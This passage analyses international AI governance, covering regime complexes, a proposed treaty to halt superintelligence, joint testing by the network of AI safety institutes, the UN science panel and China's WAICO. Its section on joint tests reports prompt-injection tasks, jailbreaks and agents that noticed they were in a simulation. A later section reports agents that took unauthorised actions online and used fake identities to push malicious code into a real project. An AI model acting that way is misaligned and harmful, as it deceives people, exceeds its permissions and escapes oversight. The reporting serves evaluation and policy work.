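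Governments accepted only part of even this modest plan. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they agreed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both of which the UN has since created. But Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that governments would not let the UN Secretariat manage a fund and left standards to existing organisations. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, recalls "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The standards exchange and the fund would have tied separate programmes together, so supporters of linked institutions have as much reason to worry about this outcome as supporters of an agency.

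### Klein and Patrick's case for a regime complex

Six months earlier, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick had argued for a regime complex in a working paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They say governments need a shared understanding of the science, common norms and standards, wide access to AI's benefits, and a way to deter and respond to destabilising uses, including any dangers from artificial general intelligence. They expect each of these to require several institutions, most of them existing bodies with wider mandates.

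They think separate institutions suit this work for three reasons:

- **Division of labour.** Different bodies can make progress on different subjects at the same time.
- **Selective membership.** Governments can choose who takes part in each. Every state might join a UN body, while a few capable or like-minded states handle a subject that needs speed, and companies and campaign groups hold full membership elsewhere.
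- **Progress without treaties.** Institutions can start with non-binding principles instead of waiting for a treaty that may never come.

Of these, only selective membership calls for separate organisations. A single organisation can divide work between departments, and it can operate without a treaty, as the Basel Committee does. But it cannot easily treat China as a full member for some purposes and an outsider for others, which is roughly what Western governments have wanted. Britain invited China to its 2023 summit on AI safety, while the G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers without China.

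Klein and Patrick concede two drawbacks. Without an authoritative institution, or even a coordinator, bodies may duplicate or contradict one another and leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied states can also more easily go forum shopping or found competing bodies. Klein and Patrick recommend negotiating shared principles from the outset and including rival states in at least some forums. But the same governments whose quarrels rule out a single body would have to agree on those principles. Klein and Patrick themselves cite cyberspace as a warning, because discord between the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there.

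### Strengthening what already exists

In an article for the journal *International Affairs*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, explain in more detail why they think a central body is out of reach. They call the existing arrangement a weak regime complex, because its institutions have some links but mostly work apart. They see little harm in this where the subjects are unrelated, as with autonomous weapons and technical standards for business software. It does more damage where several bodies write principles on one subject, and the principles themselves are often too vague to guide anyone. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, for example, yet Roberts and colleagues contrast the EU's move to ban facial recognition with China's acceptance of software that recognises ethnicity. (The EU's final law still lets police use facial recognition in some cases.)

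They see three obstacles to anything stronger. First, there is no world government to enforce promises, and states distrust one another's intentions because they treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls on chips were undermining cooperation. Second, international organisations work badly because they have many more members than they once did, face harder problems and often have overlapping mandates. Third, governments disagree about what matters most. Britain has put more weight on long-term safety, and the EU on harms already happening.

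Roberts and colleagues then compare the options by asking whether each would help states and others coordinate and whether it would make decisions democratically. An agency like the IAEA would reduce friction between institutions, but they expect it to be brittle and open to capture by large companies. It would also need unprecedented powers to cover every issue that AI raises. They find a handful of specialised bodies more realistic, but worry that these would divide authority further. They would rather have existing institutions align their goals, share information better and agree on ways to settle conflicts. The OECD could supply expert guidance for now, perhaps under a G20 mandate, as with international tax, to make up for its narrow membership.

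Advocates of several linked institutions take climate policy as their main precedent. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a strong global agreement, attention moved to action by cities, companies and individual governments, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplied the science. The record since then is mixed. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2009, but nobody knows what a central regime would have achieved.

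The comparison is also slanted towards their conclusion. They reject a central body largely because rival governments would not agree to it today, but the strong regime complex they prefer would need close coordination among those same governments. They admit that it "may sound fanciful". However, governments can build a regime complex in pieces, and a dispute in one forum need not stop work in another.

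### A network of networks

Writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in February 2025, Kerry and colleagues go further and see having many institutions as a strength. They call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. They argue that several overlapping bodies would provide redundancy, as on the internet, where traffic can take another route when one link fails. The successes and failures of these bodies would also serve as natural experiments.

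The G7 is their best example. In 2023, through its Hiroshima process, it adopted principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. A group of supporters grew to include 49 governments outside the G7. The OECD, which had suitable staff, took over the administration and developed a system for companies to report on how they were following the code. The whole process took under two years. But the code is voluntary, and developers that sign up to it give up little.

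A more serious weakness of the internet comparison is that AI governance has no equivalent of the shared protocols that let independent networks exchange traffic. A message also needs only one working route to arrive, but a ban on a dangerous practice fails if there is even one way around it. Kerry and colleagues accept that divergent rules can allow a race to the bottom and regulatory arbitrage. They also think that any wider agreement on military AI depends on the United States and China agreeing first.

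By the end of 2025, some writers had stopped treating coherence as a goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules, and that companies should learn to live with them. The article covers how banks, hospitals and city governments adopt AI, and expressly excludes infrastructure such as chips and data centres. It is persuasive within those limits, since a country can regulate medical software well without China's consent, but it gives no reason to leave the training of frontier models to a patchwork of rules.

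### Feasible and sufficient

These arguments are mostly about feasibility, meaning what governments would agree to. Whether an arrangement would be sufficient if they did agree is a separate question. Even if a central body is infeasible today, several linked bodies may not be enough. For some jobs, perhaps no design is both feasible and sufficient.

Much depends on how separate efforts combine, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983. For some goods, only the total counts. Each tonne of carbon dioxide a city avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other cities do. For other goods, the outcome depends on the weakest contribution. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.

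Training officials, widening access to computing power and collecting incident reports depend mostly on total effort, so linked bodies can do a great deal of good even if many countries stay away. Scientific assessment is easier still, because one excellent report can serve everybody. Preventing a catastrophe that any one laboratory could cause depends much more on the least careful regime, because twenty careful national regimes would not make up for a reckless one. The climate precedent therefore supports Roberts and colleagues on most of AI policy, but gives them little support on the part that worries advocates of a central authority.

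Defenders of several linked institutions can reply that safeguards need to hold in only a few countries while only a few can build a dangerous model. But this supports a critical-mass agreement that includes the United States and China, which is different from a loose network of all countries.

### An authority that can forbid

Bayer (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from fragmentation. Bayer argues that no existing authority can coordinate a global response, and proposes an International AI Governance Organisation to prevent catastrophes. The most detailed case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue that systems far smarter than humans could cause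 human extinction and that nobody knows how to make them safe. They want governments to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

They argue against weaker measures. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Voluntary registration of chips would not help, because each side would suspect the other of hiding some.

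Scher and colleagues' plan would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and that limit, and leave smaller runs alone. Any such threshold becomes less effective as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model. At the threefold annual reduction they cite, a model that requires a prohibited run today could be trained without monitoring in a little over four years. They would therefore also restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence, a measure they describe as normally a bad idea.

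The coalition would track AI chips and require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide unanimously, approve inspections at short notice and oversee a technical body that verifies how chips are used. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could then use other means to disrupt a project.

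Roberts and colleagues object that a central body would need powers over the whole range of AI issues. This does not apply to the body Scher and colleagues propose, which would have a single purpose and leave existing applications such as self-driving cars alone. Roberts and colleagues' point about competition between states does apply, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They also admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse. But they think the risk of such abuse is worse on the present course, which could leave a few people in control of a superintelligence.

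How persuasive the argument is depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A risk of that size would be a good reason to want verification and the power to forbid, but people who think it remote have little reason to accept the burdens of either.

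The plan may also be insufficient. If inspections on American or Chinese soil require unanimity, the country under suspicion could block them, and a serious quarrel between the two would paralyse the council. The plan partly allows for this by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify what the other is doing. Other states would at first have no vote on a ban that bound them, so the plan would do badly on Roberts and colleagues' test of democratic procedure.

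*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains a more limited proposal, for emergencies that no country can manage alone. Governments would prepare joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. The proposal is based on the World Health Organization's emergency committee, which is a weak precedent for such powers because it only advises the director-general, whose emergency recommendations do not bind governments.

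Chesterman sees the lack of red lines on uncontrollable and uncontainable AI as the main global deficit, though he does not propose an authority like MIRI's. He thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety. The UN advisory body reached a similar position in 2024, but it treated uncontrollable AI as a possible future reason to create a stronger institution, whereas Chesterman wants red lines now. He adds that by mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview were showing signs of changing the political calculation.

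People who disagree about the eventual form of governance can still agree on the first steps. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures while political support for a full agreement is lacking. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects an international agency to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models, then agree on safeguards, and only later monitor compliance and try out inspections. He thinks the early structures will create pressure to close loopholes. These steps could equally give governments a reason to go no further, which Cihon and colleagues feared about any weak institution.

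## 2023 to 2026: The network of AI safety institutes

Belfield's proposed route to an international agency begins with AI safety institutes (AISIs), government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain launched the first in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes, or offices doing similar work, in a network without a treaty.

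### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. It brought together ten countries, the EU and leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). The later network of AI safety institutes grew out of this smaller group, which did not include China.

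UK ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute so that the state could test models itself. By the following spring, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the EU had set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which they announced an ambition to build an international network. They intended to make their testing methods compatible and to share information about models "as appropriate". The next day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) listed more countries, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not China.

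The International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent in Seoul but were not among the founders, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members planned to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems and share the most relevant results. They would also work towards common best practices for testing, perhaps through joint exercises, and develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test. To include more countries, they would offer information and tools to those at every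 level of development. The promise in each area is qualified by a phrase such as "as appropriate".

The United States became the first chair of the network, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). TIME reported that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned the meeting against advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, noted that the American institute could be in jeopardy if the new administration scrapped the Biden executive order on AI under which the institute had been founded.

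### Three joint tests

Two teams can give the same model the same test and get different scores, so governments need common methods before they can rely on each other's results. The network's members ran three joint exercises to measure these differences and find their causes.

| Exercise | Members taking part | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests | School maths, reading comprehension, ability in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B |
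| February 2025 | All except the United States | Safeguards against harmful requests in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 |
| July 2025 | All except the United States | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking | Two unnamed models for each part |

The three institutes ran the pilot on an openly available model with public tests. They knew that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, but they were studying their own procedures more than the model, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). On the maths problems, Singapore first reported 89.9% correct answers, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text and how much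 text they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

The reading test produced a bigger gap, which no correction could remove. The Americans scored the model at 82.7 out of 100 and the British at 73.3, because the Americans had told it to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If two regulators both barred any model scoring above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, a gap of this size might lead one to bar a model that the other allowed.

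In the second exercise, led by Singapore, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, and speakers of each language judged the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in the other languages than in English, though the gap was within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring them. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions anyway. These results are only indicative, because each comes from a single run and most languages had few reviewers.

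The third exercise tested agents, models that plan their own steps and use software tools. In its first part, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

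The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are easy to misread because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to carry it out. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed during execution. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently outside the test. Members also used two other models as automatic judges, which disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient.

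In the second part, British, EU and Australian teams tested two models on hacking tasks under varying conditions. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may understate the agents' abilities.

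The exercises are weak evidence about the safety of AI products, and the published reports on the last two do not identify which model got which score. The exercises are better evidence that the institutes can work together. Few governments could have found reviewers for all these languages alone, and in the pilot a mistake in one country's code was found because two others had run the same test.

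### Guidance for outside evaluators

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members published eight points of consensus. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain their results are. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions on which members and companies had not agreed. These include whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, and how much to publish when a method could help people misuse a model. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test questions about biological weapons.

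The Network, now known by the initials of its new name, NAAIMES, published its first full guidance in July 2026, when members met again in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. An evaluator who wants to measure the risk of cyber misuse, for instance, would first define which ability matters and then look for a public test of it. The evaluator would check that the test still distinguishes between strong models, and that the models are unlikely to have seen the questions in training. The evaluator would then try different prompts and settings to bring out the model's full ability, the step that led to different American and British scores in the pilot. If another model does the grading, the evaluator would compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

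The guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents or of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It can help evaluators produce a sound score but doesn't help them judge whether that score is alarming, even though in 2024 the founders had given the interpretation of results as their example of what guidance should cover.

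In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members promise further guidance, particularly on agents. An incident in July 2026 shows why this is urgent. Agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute had given the agents internet access and had not actively monitored them. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself.

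### Access by permission

The Network sets no binding rules. Its members have promised to consult and cooperate, but the mission statement does not oblige any government to test models, publish results or act on them. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it gets that power from European law, not the Network.

Members test unreleased models under national or bilateral arrangements. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, the American and British institutes have jointly tested a model before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests but has no legal power to make companies share their models.

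In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

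The British institute regained early access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) calls the reversal a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international safety work. The quick recovery shows that cooperation between the two governments is fairly robust. But 17 days could be long enough for a company to release a model that outsiders had not tested, and the British government had no legal power to prevent it.

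Wählisch writes that an institute relying on goodwill may lose access to a developer's next model if it criticises the developer too forcefully, while the developer can mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. Legal powers would remove some of this pressure in Britain, but American companies build many of the most important models, and a British law could be hard to enforce against a developer under instructions from the US government.

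### The loss of the word "safety"

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mission that gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Slides by Korea AISI show that the Network had also not settled who would chair it between the Paris summit of February 2025 and July.

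At the San Diego meeting that December, the members adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The news service MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

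Supporters of the Network can see the new name as a sensible adaptation. Members had been studying measurement from the start, so it describes their work more accurately. It may also have helped to keep the United States involved. The United States led the pilot but is not among the participants in the second and third exercises, both held after Trump came to office. After the renaming, NIST published the members' points of consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the guidance of July 2026 builds mainly on a NIST document. The timing fits this explanation, though the British announcement did not offer it.

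Critics can answer that the purpose changed along with the name. In 2024 the founders wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "minimize harm". A year later the British government presented measurement as a way to build public trust, which would speed up adoption and bring jobs and growth. Critics of the US Atomic Energy Commission had objected to the same mixture of testing and promotion. The 2026 guidance gives this reading some support, because it leaves out several subjects that bear directly on harm, such as weak safeguards and help with dangerous tasks.

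The critics' case is stronger against the Network than against its members. The British institute still tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, whatever the Network is called. The guidance may have started with automated tests for the stated reason, that new evaluators are likely to run those first. If the promised work on agents covers safeguards and harmful behaviour, the renaming will look like a small concession to keep the United States, the largest AI power, in the Network. Judging by the work published so far, though, members have kept the United States in by concentrating on subjects its government does not object to.

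### The Network and the six considerations

Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected a central body to have more political power than scattered ones, and the Network has very little. It has no control over rules, markets or supplies. Its members can persuade companies to fix faults, but that influence belongs to each institute and depends on its access. The September 2026 dispute involved the governments of two members, and the Network had no agreed rule on access that either could invoke. A treaty guaranteeing access might have made the White House's request more awkward, although Washington probably would not have signed one.

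The Network does better on efficiency. In the third exercise, Singapore ran the tests on fraud and data leaks, France and Kenya supplied extra tasks, and each country's staff reviewed answers in languages they knew. Kenya's contribution included ten fraud tasks and the review in Kiswahili, so a country without a frontier developer could add something that the richer members lacked. The institutes still compete with companies, and to some extent with one another, for the same few specialists. Participation is also narrow. Kenya is the only African member, there are no members from Latin America, and India has an institute but does not belong.

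The Network went from the Seoul statement to the San Francisco meeting in six months, far less time than any of the treaties Cihon and colleagues used to illustrate how slow central bodies are. Its first guidance document came twenty months after the launch, and by then agents had moved beyond the kind of test it covers. The Network has also proved more resilient than it looked in November 2024. After the chair's government changed and the chair's own institute got a new mission, the other nine institutes carried on testing. A central organisation that depended on American money and staff might have stopped. But a network can survive a change of government more easily when membership demands so little, so this record is only weak evidence of how a distributed arrangement with real obligations would fare.

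States often accept a small membership in order to get strict commitments, but the Network has ten members and no strict commitments. Its small membership matters little for work on methods, since anyone can read and use the guidance. A limit on frontier AI would need China's participation, but China has never belonged to the Network and has promoted its own organisation.

Germany is the most likely new member of the Network. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, which is to study the risks of advanced models and work with foreign partners on common standards. The government has not yet decided the institute's powers. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, employment and health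 care. Membership would suit either mandate, and Germany signed the Seoul statement, but in July 2026 the Network still had its original ten members. Existing members have added capacity instead. Australia, for example, contributed to the guidance through its own AI Safety Institute, according to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

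Governments have little reason to go forum shopping when the network imposes no obligations on them. Developers have slightly more reason, because they can choose which institutes to work with and when, and could favour one that tests gently or publishes little. Shared testing methods reduce what developers would gain by doing so, but do not help if a company avoids testing altogether.

The Network has achieved most in policy coordination. Members have compared their testing software, and several national institutes now use the British tool, Inspect. The Network's guidance draws on American work and refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. European regulators could therefore come to treat a voluntary method as the normal way to meet a legal duty, as governments have done with technical standards. Each country still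 makes the hardest decisions itself. Two members could follow the same procedure, get the same score for a model, and disagree about whether its developer should release it.

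## 2025 to 2026: The UN bodies and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While the Network of safety institutes ran its joint tests, governments set up two projects open to all states. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly forum. In July 2026 China brought 29 states together in Shanghai to sign the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither project has any power over AI developers.

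### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments had promised both UN bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, following proposals from the Secretary-General's advisory body. The General Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025, when it adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals for three years, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Both cover only non-military AI.

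The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual summary that may inform policy but must not prescribe it. It can also write shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects. It cannot test models itself or require companies to disclose anything.

Even so, the United States opposed it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, by then the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and competence.

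A similar American complaint held up the Canadian and French panel in 2019. The General Assembly could outvote the United States, and two Americans now sit on the UN panel as individuals. But the panel still depends on information from developers, and the United States, which has more influence over the leading developers than any other government, does not think the panel should exist.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. According to the report, safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It covers seven areas, including economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. It also describes a problem for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late once the evidence is clear.

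The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit, had already appeared in January 2025, although the UN presents its own assessment as the first of its kind. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and also sits on the UN panel, so the two are unlikely to contradict each other seriously. The UN panel covers a wider subject and has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, while the older report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI. If either became the accepted account of the evidence, scientific assessment would have a dominant global institution, as it does in climate policy, and would be the first function of AI governance to have one.

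The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Its themes included the gap in computing power and skills between rich and poor countries. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report is meant to inform it.

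The Dialogue is a real gain in access for the hundred states that had joined none of the leading AI initiatives in 2024, but it gives them little power because it cannot adopt binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, finds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, and thinks this leaves an opening for organisations such as WAICO.

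### What the Shanghai agreement provides

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, together with a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance. WAICO had a host city but no members for a year, and Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, notes that no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing on 16 July 2026.

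The agreement gives the organisation broad purposes, including widening access to AI, expanding cooperation and dealing with risks together. Magliveras describes more practical functions. WAICO will run a platform that matches countries needing AI technology with countries able to supply it, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and try to align national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also supposed to promote convergence with the UN's work. Like the UN bodies, it deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras lists no licensing, inspection or enforcement functions.

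Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no political or technical conditions. But the Council, where the members make decisions, must approve each application, and without set conditions a rejected applicant cannot point to criteria it has met. The Council may also admit non-members and international organisations as observers. The only other organ is a Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions.

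The Council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members are present. A proposal can therefore pass with few votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras puts the number for 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. He also warns that, with three members, one vote in favour could carry a decision. If abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual, this could happen only if the other member present abstained.

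On paper, China has no veto in the organisation it designed, and other members could outvote it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, a single state can block a decision. The voting rule strongly favours what some supporters of a central body want, which is for weaker states to have a say. But they would also want the votes to decide something that strong states need, and the United States, the strongest AI power, has stayed away.

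China's influence is more likely to come through money and technology. Members will pay yearly contributions based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. WAICO can also earn revenue from its own projects and, if the Council approves, accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments. The agreement bars outside donors from distorting WAICO's aims but leaves the details to financial rules that the Council has yet to write. Chinese developers are obvious candidates to supply both donations and technology, so members will need a way to tell whether a developer is helping WAICO or marketing its own products.

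The agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries were founding members, Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported. The agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

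The low threshold lets WAICO start work quickly but could leave it with very few full members for some time. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if membership did not then grow substantially, because some members might withdraw, which the agreement allows on a year's notice.

WAICO went from proposal to signature in under twelve months, partly because it places light obligations on its members. Three days after the signing, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reported that joining would not affect a country's cooperation with others or unnecessarily constrain its development of AI.

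### Who joined

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists 16 signatories in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam. No member of the G7 or the OECD signed. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates did not sign either, although they belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies.

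SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the signatories account for nearly half of the world's land and people. That estimate is generous, since their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or roughly two-fifths of humanity, and China accounts for more than 40% of that total. Representatives of more than a hundred countries attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, so most of the governments represented there had not signed.

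Some of the countries that did sign remain part of other bodies and agreements. Kenya is a founding member of the Network. Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI two years earlier, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Since WAICO does not demand an exclusive commitment, a government can take training from WAICO, testing methods from the Network and principles from the OECD. This suits a country with little AI industry of its own, as long as the three bodies do not ask it to adopt incompatible rules.

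### Where a coding study placed WAICO

The month before the signing, William Guey and four colleagues tried to place WAICO among existing arrangements. Their draft, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compares fifteen international instruments and institutions. They chose prominent examples from four groups (Western bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of developing countries and Chinese-led initiatives) and coded each from a public document.

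They recorded how each arrangement admits members and how broad its membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They gave up to five points for formal structure, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they scored how strongly each document stresses certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

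A document that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3. These are eight of the fifteen results.

| Arrangement | Who can join | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
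| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The Network | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. Only China's 2023 initiative had held that position, and it was a declaration, not a standing organisation. They see a second pole forming in AI governance, with WAICO as its first institutional base.

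The scoring makes this gap look wider than it is. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1, as the UNESCO recommendation does, rather than 0. UNESCO's text is also universal, and it scores only half a point from the Chinese initiative that counts as filling the empty position. That difference could disappear if one coder judged a single principle differently, and Guey and colleagues did not test whether separate coders would agree.

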